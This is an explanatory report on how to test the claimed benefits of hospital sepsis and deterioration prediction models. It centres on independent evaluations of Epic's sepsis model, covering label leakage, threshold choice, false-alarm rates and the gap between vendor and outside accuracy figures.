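# Testing claims that deployed AI systems bring real-world benefits: lessons from hospital early-warning models

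## Hospital early-warning models and the claims made for them

A hospital early-warning model is software that repeatedly scores patients for the risk of a bad event, such as sepsis or death, and alerts staff when a score passes a set level, called the alert threshold. Patients who are about to become dangerously ill often show signs of it hours earlier, and staff on a busy ward miss some of those signs. A computer that checks every chart every few minutes should miss fewer. Catching more signs does not necessarily make patients better off, and finding out whether it does takes a different kind of evidence from the accuracy figures that vendors quote.

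### Sepsis, deterioration and the value of time

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection makes organs fail. According to *About Sepsis*, a page by the US public health agency CDC, at least 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or are discharged to hospice care. One in three adults who die in a US hospital had sepsis during that stay.

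Estimates of sepsis cases worldwide vary with the definition used. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the international treatment guideline, gives a figure of roughly 49 million a year. *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Global Sepsis Collaborators, 2025) estimates 128 million for 2019 and 166 million for 2021, after the Covid-19 pandemic began. It defines sepsis more broadly than earlier estimates did, counting more patients whose records showed an infection and failing organs but no sepsis diagnosis. No single test can establish whether an individual patient has sepsis, so clinicians have to judge from all the evidence. Anyone who tests a sepsis model must therefore first decide what will count as sepsis.

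Ward deterioration is a broader problem, in which a patient on an ordinary ward gets worse from infection, bleeding, a failing heart or another cause until the heart stops, the patient dies or staff make an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Muralitharan, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration*, note that abnormal vital signs frequently appear between a few hours and a few days before such events. Early-warning models are meant to use this window.

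The benefit of treating sepsis hours earlier is less certain than hospital posters suggest. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* recommend that doctors ideally give antibiotics within an hour to patients who probably have sepsis, or who may have septic shock (sepsis with failing circulation). If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, doctors have three hours to investigate. The 2026 review *Clinical Outcomes for Emergency Department Presentations of Sepsis* cites some observational studies that found mortality rose by 7–9% with each hour of delay.

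But Prescott and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on antibiotic timing as "very low". One of their main reasons is confounding, which is a difference between the compared groups, other than the thing under study, that affects the outcome. Suppose doctors treat a feverish 50-year-old with obvious pneumonia within an hour, and a confused 85-year-old with no fever after four hours. If more patients like the second one die, the cause may be the delay, or it may be their age and frailty. Confounding can also make fast treatment look worse than it is, because staff often treat the sickest patients first.

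The guideline panel combined a meta-analysis of 42 observational studies, covering 190,896 patients, with two later observational studies and two randomised trials. Earlier antibiotics were associated with fewer deaths, most consistently in septic shock, though the margins of error included no difference. The two trials showed no fall in deaths, but they were poorly suited to detecting one because they enrolled mainly patients without shock and the gap between early and late treatment was well under three hours. Some 10–30% of patients whom doctors first treat for sepsis turn out not to have a bacterial infection, so an alert that leads doctors to give antibiotics earlier will also lead them to give some that don't help.

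### From the chart to the bedside

Older early-warning scores are sums that a nurse can do on paper. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) gives points for how far heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, oxygen level, temperature and alertness stray from normal, and adds them up. Muralitharan and colleagues point out that this sum doesn't show whether the patient is improving or getting worse, and that it treats each sign separately, although a fast pulse means something different when the patient has a fever. Machine-learning models derive their rules from past records and can take account of trends and combinations of signs.

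The best-known sepsis model comes from Epic Systems. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 53% of US hospitals use Epic's electronic record software. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model works. The first version was a logistic regression, which gives each item in the record a weight and turns the total into a probability. The second is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it. Both versions score every patient in the emergency department or on a ward from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

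In an invented case, a 68-year-old woman had bowel surgery two days ago. At two in the morning, a nurse records a temperature of 37.8°C and a pulse of 92, and the model gives her a score of 11. By five, her temperature is 38.5°C, her pulse is 114, her breathing is faster and her blood pressure is slowly falling. Her next score is 34, above the hospital's threshold of 30, so an alert appears on the nurse's screen. The nurse examines her and calls a doctor, who suspects that the surgical join in her bowel is leaking. The doctor takes blood cultures to identify the germ, measures lactate (a sign of poor blood flow to tissues) and starts antibiotics before six.

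If her blood pressure then drops too far, the guideline suggests giving her at least 2.1 litres of fluid (30 millilitres per kilogram) within three hours, followed by drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Surgeons should look for the leak and deal with it, ideally within six hours of the diagnosis.

Suppose the patient recovers. To credit the model, one has to know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to her without the system. The nurse might already have been about to call for help. The doctor might have found her on the seven o'clock round, and the extra hour or two might have made no difference. Or she might have died. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so every study of benefit has to estimate it from other patients, and most of the possible errors in such a study arise in that estimate.

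### Measuring how well a model predicts

Prediction is much easier to study, because it requires only the model's scores and a record of who became ill. Vendors and researchers most often quote the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition above a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. A sepsis model with an AUROC of 0.85 gives the patient who will develop sepsis the higher score in 85 of 100 such pairs, on average. The AUROC does not depend on the score threshold that triggers an alert, so it cannot by itself be used to estimate how many alerts a nurse will see.

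The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 of every 1,000 hospital patients develop sepsis as a complication of their care. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with that rate, a model with a fixed alert threshold would have about 15 cases to detect.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags: at 80%, it flags 12 of the 15. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged: at 80%, it correctly passes over 788 of the 985 patients without sepsis and flags the other 197. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that turn out to be true cases. Here that is 12 out of 209, or just under 6%. In general,

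PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. The formula explains why a model that sounds good can produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis instead of 15, the same model would have a PPV of 31%, with no change to the software.

The invented figures are close to real ones. Prescott and colleagues cite a comparison of 221,429 ambulance records in which NEWS2, the updated version of NEWS, had a sensitivity of 73%, a specificity of 82% and a PPV of 6.5%. A hospital can raise its alert threshold to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more cases. If it keeps the threshold low, staff may start to ignore alerts after seeing many false ones, a problem known as alert fatigue.

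All of these figures depend on who counts as a case. Wong and colleagues used a standard research definition of sepsis, a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected if staff had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics within a set window. This rule is sensible for searching hundreds of thousands of records, but it means that a septic patient whose infection nobody suspected counts as a non-case, and a model's alert for that patient counts as a false alarm.

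A model can also do well on the records it was built from and badly elsewhere, because patients and habits of testing and charting differ from place to place. External validation is a test of the model on patients from outside those records, ideally run by people independent of its maker. For example, a team at a county hospital in Ohio might test a model that a company built on data from teaching hospitals in Boston. Epic's first model did poorly in several external validations.

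### Four claims that are easy to run together

Someone who calls an early-warning model a success may mean any of these:

1. The model predicts well.
2. Staff act on its alerts.
3. Care changes as a result.
4. Patients do better than they otherwise would have.

Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that a model predicts well, researchers can run it on old records, or on current patients without showing staff the scores, and compare the scores with what happened. Most studies test only this claim. Of the 24 studies of machine-learning systems that Muralitharan and colleagues reviewed, 23 were retrospective, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.97. In a retrospective study, no nurse sees an alert and no patient gets different treatment, so even a perfect result is not evidence for the other three claims. A model might have an excellent AUROC because it picks out patients whom doctors are already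 treating.

To see whether staff act on alerts, a hospital can check its logs for how many alerts somebody opened, how soon a nurse went to the bedside, and what the doctor ordered next. Logs cannot show that the alert was the reason for these actions. In the invented case, the record would show an alert just after five and antibiotics before six even if the nurse had already decided to call.

Showing that alerts changed care requires a comparison group without alerts and a process measure, which is a measure of what staff did, such as how quickly they gave antibiotics. Process measures change more readily than death rates, and it is tempting to use them as a substitute. Prescott and colleagues describe a randomised trial in 872 emergency patients of a protocol for completing the first steps of sepsis treatment within one hour. Patients under the protocol got antibiotics 73 minutes sooner.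 Their risk of death was 0.81 times that of the other group, but the margin of error ran from 0.48 to 1.39, which is compatible with halving the risk or raising it by more than a third. Among studies of ambulance crews who warn the hospital that a patient may have sepsis, three likewise found faster treatment, but only one reported fewer deaths from sepsis.

The claim that matters to patients is that they do better, and it is the hardest to support. The most direct test is a randomised trial. Researchers usually randomise whole wards or hospitals, because the same nurses look after everyone on a ward and cannot easily work with alerts for some patients and not others. Comparing deaths before and after installation costs less, but a mild winter, extra staff or a new treatment protocol can also reduce deaths. Subtracting the change in deaths at hospitals that never installed the system helps,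 provided that deaths at both sets of hospitals would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

A tool's result on one claim does not settle whether the next claim is true. The bedside score qSOFA identified only 23% of sepsis cases in the ambulance records, and the guideline panel recommends against relying on it alone for screening. Yet the panel also cites a large randomised trial in which qSOFA-based alerts, combined with staff training and feedback, were associated with fewer deaths, even among patients without sepsis. Perhaps patients benefited because a nurse and a doctor went to check on them. If so, the benefit came from the whole programme, and a hospital that installs only the software should not expect the same result.

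The panel considered a group of newer, rapid sepsis tests, one of which uses AI to combine blood markers with the patient's record. It recommended none of them because, although better diagnosis might help patients, no study had measured whether it did. Its only comment on AI screening was that future research should include comparative studies.

### How many hospitals use the models, and how many test them

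Despite this caution, many hospitals have adopted the models. Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018 and version 2 in 2022. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, according to company figures reported by Wong and colleagues.

National surveys cover predictive models of every kind, but the most common use is predicting what will happen to inpatients. In *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 US hospitals for 2023. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*, reports that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, 61% evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. According to the abstract, quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, the 61% is a share of the hospitals that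 used models and refers to tests on data from their own health system. So only about 40% of all hospitals both used a model and had checked its accuracy locally. Most users, 79%, had models from the company that supplied their record software.

ONC, the US government's health-IT office, has later figures from the same survey series. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic health records. Of those hospitals, 82% had tested the accuracy of at least some models, and 71% had tested all or most. The corresponding figures for 2023 were 80% and 63%, so Nong's 61% probably leaves out hospitals that had tested only a few models. Local testing is becoming more common, though hospitals reported these figures themselves and only about half of those surveyed in 2024 replied. Richwine and colleagues report that 70% of hospitals in the newest survey, from 2025, used AI to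 predict inpatients' risks.

An accuracy test measures only how well the model predicts. ONC also found that 79% of users did some evaluation or monitoring after installation, which could include anything from counting alerts to studying deaths. Hospitals that were small, rural or outside a larger hospital group were less likely to test accuracy on their own patients. Nong is concerned that hospitals with few resources buy off-the-shelf models that developers may have designed for a very different population. A hospital that cannot run its own test may have only the vendor's accuracy figures to rely on.

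## The vendor's accuracy figures and what outside tests found

For several years, the main figure available to hospitals deciding whether to switch on the first version of Epic's sepsis model was an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from Epic's own documents, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. By 2021, 170 Epic customers with hundreds of hospitals in total were using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (2021). That year, researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital was one of those customers, published a test on their own patients that found an AUROC of 0.63.

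### What Epic built

Epic developed the model from about 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the records came from three health systems and dated from 2013 to 2015. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which means it was fitted in a way that discourages large weights, so chance patterns in the training data affect the score less.

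Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) reviewed the "model briefs" that Epic writes for customers and published a list of the model's inputs in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*. The inputs are demographics, existing illnesses, lab results, medication orders, the patient's lines, drains and airway tubes, and the SIRS criteria, which are simple signs of inflammation such as fever and a fast pulse. The model uses them to calculate the probability that the patient will soon become septic or nearly so. Some of these inputs, especially medication orders, describe what a doctor has already decided to do rather than the state of the patient's body.

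Epic trained the model to predict sepsis as recorded in hospital bills. Billing data is convenient because every US hospital stay produces a bill, so nobody has to read 405,000 charts. But Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, points out in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that "people bill differently across services and hospitals". Suppose two patients have the same pneumonia and the same failing kidneys, but one hospital bills for sepsis and the other only for pneumonia. Only the first patient would count as a sepsis case in training.

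Singh also objected that Epic dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model was therefore trained to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The training data poorly represented patients whose sepsis doctors overlook, though an early warning would help those patients most.

Epic told the Pew Charitable Trusts, a US research and policy organisation, that the Michigan team had defined sepsis differently from the model, according to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. The two sides therefore agree on much of the reason for the gap, but disagree about which number a hospital should care about. Singh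 has the better case, because hospitals don't buy sepsis alerts to predict billing codes.

### The Michigan test

Andrew Wong, Singh and their colleagues used the model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They left out stays in which an alert could have reached staff, so alerts could not have changed the treatment the researchers were measuring. They used a definition of sepsis closer to those of the CDC and Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, and by that definition 2,552 of the stays, or 7%, involved sepsis.

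At Michigan's alert threshold, a score of 6 out of 100, the model flagged 18% of all patients. Fierce Healthcare reports a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12% at that threshold. The model missed 1,709 of the septic patients, or 67%. A doctor would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case of sepsis.

The Michigan team found that 183 septic patients had a score above the threshold and had not received antibiotics in time. Because these patients made up only 7% of all 2,552 cases, the team concluded that the model would add little to what doctors already did. Epic cited the same patients in the model's favor, saying in a statement quoted by Jercich that it would probably have identified "183 patients who otherwise might have been missed".

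That 7% is a share of all 2,552 patients, including those whom doctors treated promptly. Many readers misunderstood it. Slashdot's *A Hospital Algorithm Designed to Predict a Deadly Condition Misses Most Cases*, for example, describes it as the share of physician-missed cases that the tool caught, and the paper's wording is easy to read that way. Slashdot also reports that staff quickly identified and treated around two-thirds of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed. That leaves somewhat under 600 whom neither the model nor the staff caught in time. Including the 183 whom the model flagged but staff were late to treat, the total is roughly 750 patients, so the model flagged about a quarter of the cases that staff were late with.

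A quarter is much better than 7%, but it is still low for a tool that Epic says is meant to find the patients who are hard to spot. Staff would also have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each of the 183. No alerts went out, so nobody knows how many of the 183 they would have helped. Finding that out takes a trial, such as the randomised one at the MetroHealth hospital system.

Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold in a "hypothetical configuration". It said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one. Hospitals do have to choose thresholds to suit their staff, but this one was not hypothetical. The hospital's operations committee had chosen it, and it was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but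 the model would then have missed even more than 67% of cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain the gap between an AUROC of 0.63 and one of 0.76, because AUROC is calculated across all thresholds.

Epic also said that the team had skipped the local analysis and tuning that should come before deployment. Choosing a threshold doesn't change the AUROC, so skipping that kind of tuning cannot explain the low result. Refitting the weights to Michigan's own patients might well have helped, but if the model needed that, a hospital could not learn much from Epic's figures of 0.76 to 0.83 about how the model would perform as delivered.

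### How a doctor's suspicion gets into the score

In machine learning, the label is the answer that developers train a model to give, which here is sepsis or no sepsis. Label leakage happens when the inputs contain traces of the answer that won't be available when a prediction would be useful.

An antibiotic order is a trace of this kind. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order enters the record and the score rises. This counts as the model predicting sepsis, even though the doctor already suspected it before the alert. Tech Brew's *Disease-flagging medical algorithm performs substantially worse* (2021) quotes Singh telling the news site Stat that the model is "essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing".

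How much this matters depends on which scores a researcher counts. In an invented example, a 70-year-old man with a cough has a score of 5 at noon. At one o'clock, a doctor thinks he looks ill and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. His score is 14 at two, he meets the formal definition of sepsis at three, and his score is 50 by evening. Another patient never develops sepsis, and her highest score is 9.

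Researchers usually compare each patient's highest score in the period under study. Over the whole stay, the man's highest score is 50 and the other patient's is 9, so the model ranks the pair correctly. If only the scores from before the man met the definition count, his highest is 14 and the ranking is still correct. If only the scores from before the doctor acted count, his highest is 5 and the ranking is wrong.

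Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, made this comparison on 77,582 stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They could not read doctors' minds, so they took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that somebody suspected sepsis. In 85% of the septic stays, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition. These were the results, with sensitivity and PPV at Michigan's threshold of 6:

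| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row covers the same software at the same hospital. A vendor could truthfully quote the 0.87, but a hospital that took it as a measure of how well the software warns early would be badly misled. The 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The 0.62 is close to the 0.63 from 2021 because the earlier study also counted scores up to the onset of sepsis.

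The AUROC was 0.53 when Kamran and colleagues stopped counting at the first blood culture and 0.61 when they stopped at the first order for fluids. They suggest that doctors order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis is developing, so the culture marks when the doctor's judgement enters the record. Fluids are a weaker marker of that judgement, since doctors ordered them in only 29% of septic stays, typically a few minutes after the patient had met the definition of sepsis.

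Leakage may not explain the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because any model has less information early in a stay. The median septic patient had 22 lab and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, and 79 by the time they met the definition of sepsis. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

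The model without access to the orders lost 0.09, while Epic's lost 0.15. This suggests, roughly, that more than half of Epic's drop comes from the difficulty of detecting sepsis early, and the rest from leakage. The comparison also reflects poorly on Epic because a deliberately basic model, built to test a method, came within 0.02 of a commercial product used at hundreds of hospitals.

The cut-off also came too early wherever a doctor ordered a lactate test without having sepsis in mind. This may have happened in some cases, since a lactate test was the first sign of suspicion in 47% of stays, and 38% of lactate orders came from an order set, a bundle of tests and treatments that a doctor requests together. But when the researchers ignored the diagnostic tests and stopped only at the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was just 0.55. The study also covers a single medical centre.

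Other researchers came to a similar view of the alerts' timing. *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study of 2019 and 2020 data that found the model more accurate than simpler scores at its highest thresholds, but slower. Its alerts seemed to come "long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis". Epic replied that the researchers had used a threshold several points higher than most customers use, and that a lower one would have given earlier alerts.

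That is true, but it is hard to reconcile with Epic's explanation of the Michigan results. Epic blamed the false alarms at Michigan on a threshold that was too low, and the late alerts here on one that was too high. A hospital can get earlier alerts or fewer false ones by moving the threshold, but to get both it needs a model that ranks patients better.

### One model at nine hospitals

The Michigan results might not have held elsewhere. In 2023 Lyons, Singh and colleagues reported on nine hospitals in one network, with more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. According to the University of Michigan's summary, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients who had several illnesses and more patients with cancer.

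The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in sicker patients. A fever, a fast pulse and abnormal blood results stand out among people recovering from knee replacements, but on a cancer ward they are common even in patients who don't have sepsis.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs for the individual hospitals, obtained from Lyons's team. They run from 0.54 to 0.72, so even the highest is below the bottom of Epic's range. The model scored 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two with the least sepsis (4.0% and 4.8%). The pattern isn't consistent, though, since the model scored 0.70 at a hospital with 8.2% and only 0.60 at one with 6.5%.

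One team tested the model at all nine hospitals, so differences in method between research groups can't explain the spread. The Covid-19 pandemic probably doesn't explain the poor results, even though most of the data come from that period. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients with Covid about as well as patients without it.

Lyons's team concluded that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. Those hospitals also have less sepsis to find, so there may be fewer deaths for the models to help prevent. The finding also means that the AUROC on an information sheet can be nearly right for one hospital and badly wrong for another in the same network.

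### What outsiders could not check

According to the 2021 paper, no independent validation had yet been published. Epic told Pew Charitable Trusts that the paper failed to acknowledge two published studies of the model. The disagreement may be about what counts as "independent", because Fierce Healthcare mentions earlier results that Epic had reported with researchers from customer hospitals. No regulator had independently validated the model either, and Pew notes that it did not need review by the US Food and Drug Administration before hospitals used it.

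The Michigan team complained of an "underbelly of confidential" performance documents that had not been peer reviewed. Epic denied any secrecy, saying that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs, and that accuracy figures were on a website for customers. Both descriptions are fair, because hospitals that had already bought Epic's software could look these things up, but researchers elsewhere and patients could not. In 2026, the documents that Patel and colleagues cite for Epic's accuracy figures are still on a site that requires institutional access.

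Customers who did look at Epic's documentation would have found it incomplete. Lu and colleagues collected 15 published guidelines on what the documentation of a predictive model should contain and merged them into a list of 220 items. In March 2021 they used the list to check the briefs for 12 of Epic's most widely used models, including the sepsis model. The median brief covered 39% of the items that applied to it.

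That percentage sounds worse than it is. Hardly anyone would want to read a document with 220 items, and the count gives the same weight to a statement about funding as to the model's sensitivity. The individual items are more informative:

- All 12 briefs gave an AUROC. Eight gave a PPV, five a sensitivity and one a specificity.
- Four described an external validation.
- One gave the model's weights or an equivalent guide to what drove the score.
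- None gave a confidence interval or any other measure of uncertainty.
- None had a calibration plot, which shows whether, for example, 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% actually fall ill.
- None gave enough information for somebody else to reproduce the model.

The reviewers marked generously, crediting a brief with describing how to test the model in a new setting if it told readers to contact a support representative about validation. The sepsis brief was dated December 2016, before the Michigan test began collecting data, and had gone more than four years without an update.

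These gaps made the weaknesses of the sepsis model hard to find from outside. Without the model's weight on antibiotics, the best available way to test whether antibiotic orders were driving the scores was the indirect method that Kamran and colleagues used, which requires a large set of time-stamped scores from a hospital that runs the model. Kamran and colleagues offer the role of antibiotics as a hypothesis. Lu and colleagues had the documents, but copyright prevented them from publishing the passages on which they based their marks.

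Lu and colleagues looked only at Epic, so other vendors may do no better. After its data scientists discussed a draft of the paper with the researchers, Epic responded to the criticism by updating some briefs with confidence intervals and details of how it handled missing data and fitted the models.

Customers may also have been slow to ask hard questions because a hospital that is paid to adopt a model has less reason to look for its faults. *A.I. Transparency an Epic Deception*, a teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, refers to payments Epic was making to hospitals to adopt the sepsis model, and includes a discussion question on whether the company should have had to disclose them.

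### The 2026 meta-analysis

Patel and colleagues at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, searched for every peer-reviewed external validation of Epic's predictive tools published between January 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies, covering more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, and pooled the results for the five tools that had more than one study.

| Epic tool | Epic's own AUROC | Pooled AUROC in outside tests | Range across outside tests |
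|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis model, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

For the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life tools, the confidence interval of the pooled result lies below Epic's own figure. The researchers conclude that the vendor's figures appear to overestimate accuracy in real use. This is reasonable in general, but the evidence varies a lot between tools.

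For readmission, the two intervals are 0.68 to 0.73 and 0.73 to 0.74, which nearly touch. The lowest result, 0.51, comes from 467 patients who were receiving antibiotics outside hospital, a group for whom a general readmission score is unlikely to work well. At three ordinary hospitals in the Duke University system, the tool scored between 0.72 and 0.76, in line with Epic's figures.

For end-of-life care, two small studies of cancer patients lowered the pooled figure to 0.76. It is harder to tell which of these patients will die because so many are gravely ill. The third study covered 215,731 older adults, about 99% of all the patients in the pool, and found 0.82. That is still well below 0.89, but the gap is about half as large as it is for the pooled figure.

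The Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, performed almost exactly as Epic had said, so vendors' figures are not always inflated. One plausible reason Epic's figure was accurate here is that deaths and transfers have recorded times, so a vendor and an outside tester are less likely to disagree about which patients had one and when.

The sepsis shortfall is the best supported, because every outside figure in the pool falls below Epic's range. But the pool's 922,754 patients come from only three studies: the 2021 Michigan paper, Kamran's and Lyons's. The first two used the same medical centre over overlapping dates, so many of the same stays are probably counted twice. The evidence on version 1 comes from only Michigan and nine other hospitals.

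The average also depends on which figure Patel and colleagues took from Kamran's paper. They used 0.62, which is for scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Using 0.87 would have raised the average, and using 0.47 would have lowered it. Patel and colleagues also treat Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 as a confidence interval, but Lu's team found no confidence intervals in the 2021 brief. The range may originally have been just the spread between Epic's three test sites.

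For a hospital, the average of 0.65 is less useful than the variation around it. The researchers calculated that 99.7% of the variation between sites reflected real differences rather than chance. They recommend that hospitals first run a model silently, with its scores hidden from staff. They also warn of publication bias. Hospitals may not publish embarrassing results, which would mean the true average is below 0.65. The bias could also run the other way, because a famous product's failure makes a more interesting paper than its success.

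Epic responded that the studies had largely tested first-generation models. A spokesperson told TechTarget, for its article *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the current sepsis model has built-in tools for adapting it to each site, and that Epic also advises customers to validate models locally. Epic's point about versions is fair for a hospital choosing a model today, since version 2 had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 in the four-system test by Wong and colleagues, though its PPV was low. But it does not support the accuracy figures on which hospitals adopted version 1, and many organisations were still using that version in 2025.

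### A children's model, and one that travelled well

Epic's sepsis model is the most closely studied case, but the same thing has happened with sepsis software for children. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports an independent test of one vendor's model at two emergency departments of a large children's health system. The researchers used definitions of a correct prediction that accounted for the alert threshold and for when the alert appeared in practice. By those definitions, the model was less accurate than the vendor had reported. They attributed the difference to local workflows, documentation habits and patient populations.

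The task was also very hard because only about 3 in 1,000 visits involved sepsis. Yet care got somewhat faster after the hospital introduced the alert, which prompted staff to meet at the bedside. The average time to the first dose of antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance, and fluids came about 17 minutes sooner. The share of septic children who died within 30 days fell from 6% to 4%, a difference that chance could explain. These figures compare one period with another, so something other than the alert may have caused the improvement.

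Models sometimes remain accurate at new hospitals. Duke University's health system in North Carolina developed a sepsis model called Sepsis Watch for its own use. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 emergency department encounters from 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a community health system with a different patient population. The AUROC varied little across the four sites, from 0.906 to 0.960.

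Several of the study's authors are from Duke, so the test was external but not fully independent. The result also doesn't mean that Sepsis Watch would beat Epic's model by 0.3 on the same patients. Many people come to an emergency department with minor injuries such as a sprained wrist, and almost any model will score them lower than a patient with sepsis. These easy comparisons raise the AUROC. The patients in the Michigan studies were ill enough to need a hospital bed, so it was harder to tell which of them had sepsis.

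Valan and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which easy patients inflate much less. It is roughly the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity, and for Sepsis Watch it was between 0.177 and 0.252. Although the model ranks more than 90 pairs in 100 correctly, on average only about one in four to six of the patients it flags would have sepsis.

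## How counting changes the score, and how many alarms are false

Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model addresses several complaints about version 1. The developers trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, the standard research definition based on suspected infection and organ failure, rather than by billing codes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the developers started with 900 possible inputs and kept 66. A hospital can also tune the model by refitting it to the hospital's own past patients before staff see any alerts.

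Epic told Wong and colleagues that version 2 had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three test sites. Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, so this time a hospital could have relied on the vendor's figure. But researchers have also published AUROCs of 0.75, 0.62 and 0.53 for version 2, and PPVs as low as 2%. The figures differ largely because the researchers counted different things, not because anyone miscalculated.

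### One product at four health systems

Wong and colleagues collected scores from 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had tuned the model, so to compare them on equal terms, they set a separate threshold at each that flagged 60% of the patients who went on to develop sepsis. The threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copies another's threshold may get far more or far fewer alerts than it expects.

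| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, counting each stay once | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, counting every score, for sepsis within 12 hours | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| PPV, counting each stay once | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per true case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Alerts per true case within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Septic patients left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

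The rows for alerts per true case show the number needed to evaluate, which is how many alerts staff have to check to find one that is right. It equals 1 divided by the PPV, so a PPV of 4% means 25 alerts per true case.

Thirty-five alerts can come from fewer than 35 patients, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and a patient who stays above the threshold for three hours adds 12 alerts to the count. The number of alerts per case also depends on how soon sepsis has to follow. If an alert counts as correct whenever the patient develops sepsis later in the same stay, staff need to look into only four to eight alerts per case. The researchers suggest this count suits a slow response, such as adding a patient to a watch list. A nurse deciding whether to leave one patient's bedside for another's would care more about the next four hours, and at Michigan only one alert in 69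 came within four hours of sepsis.

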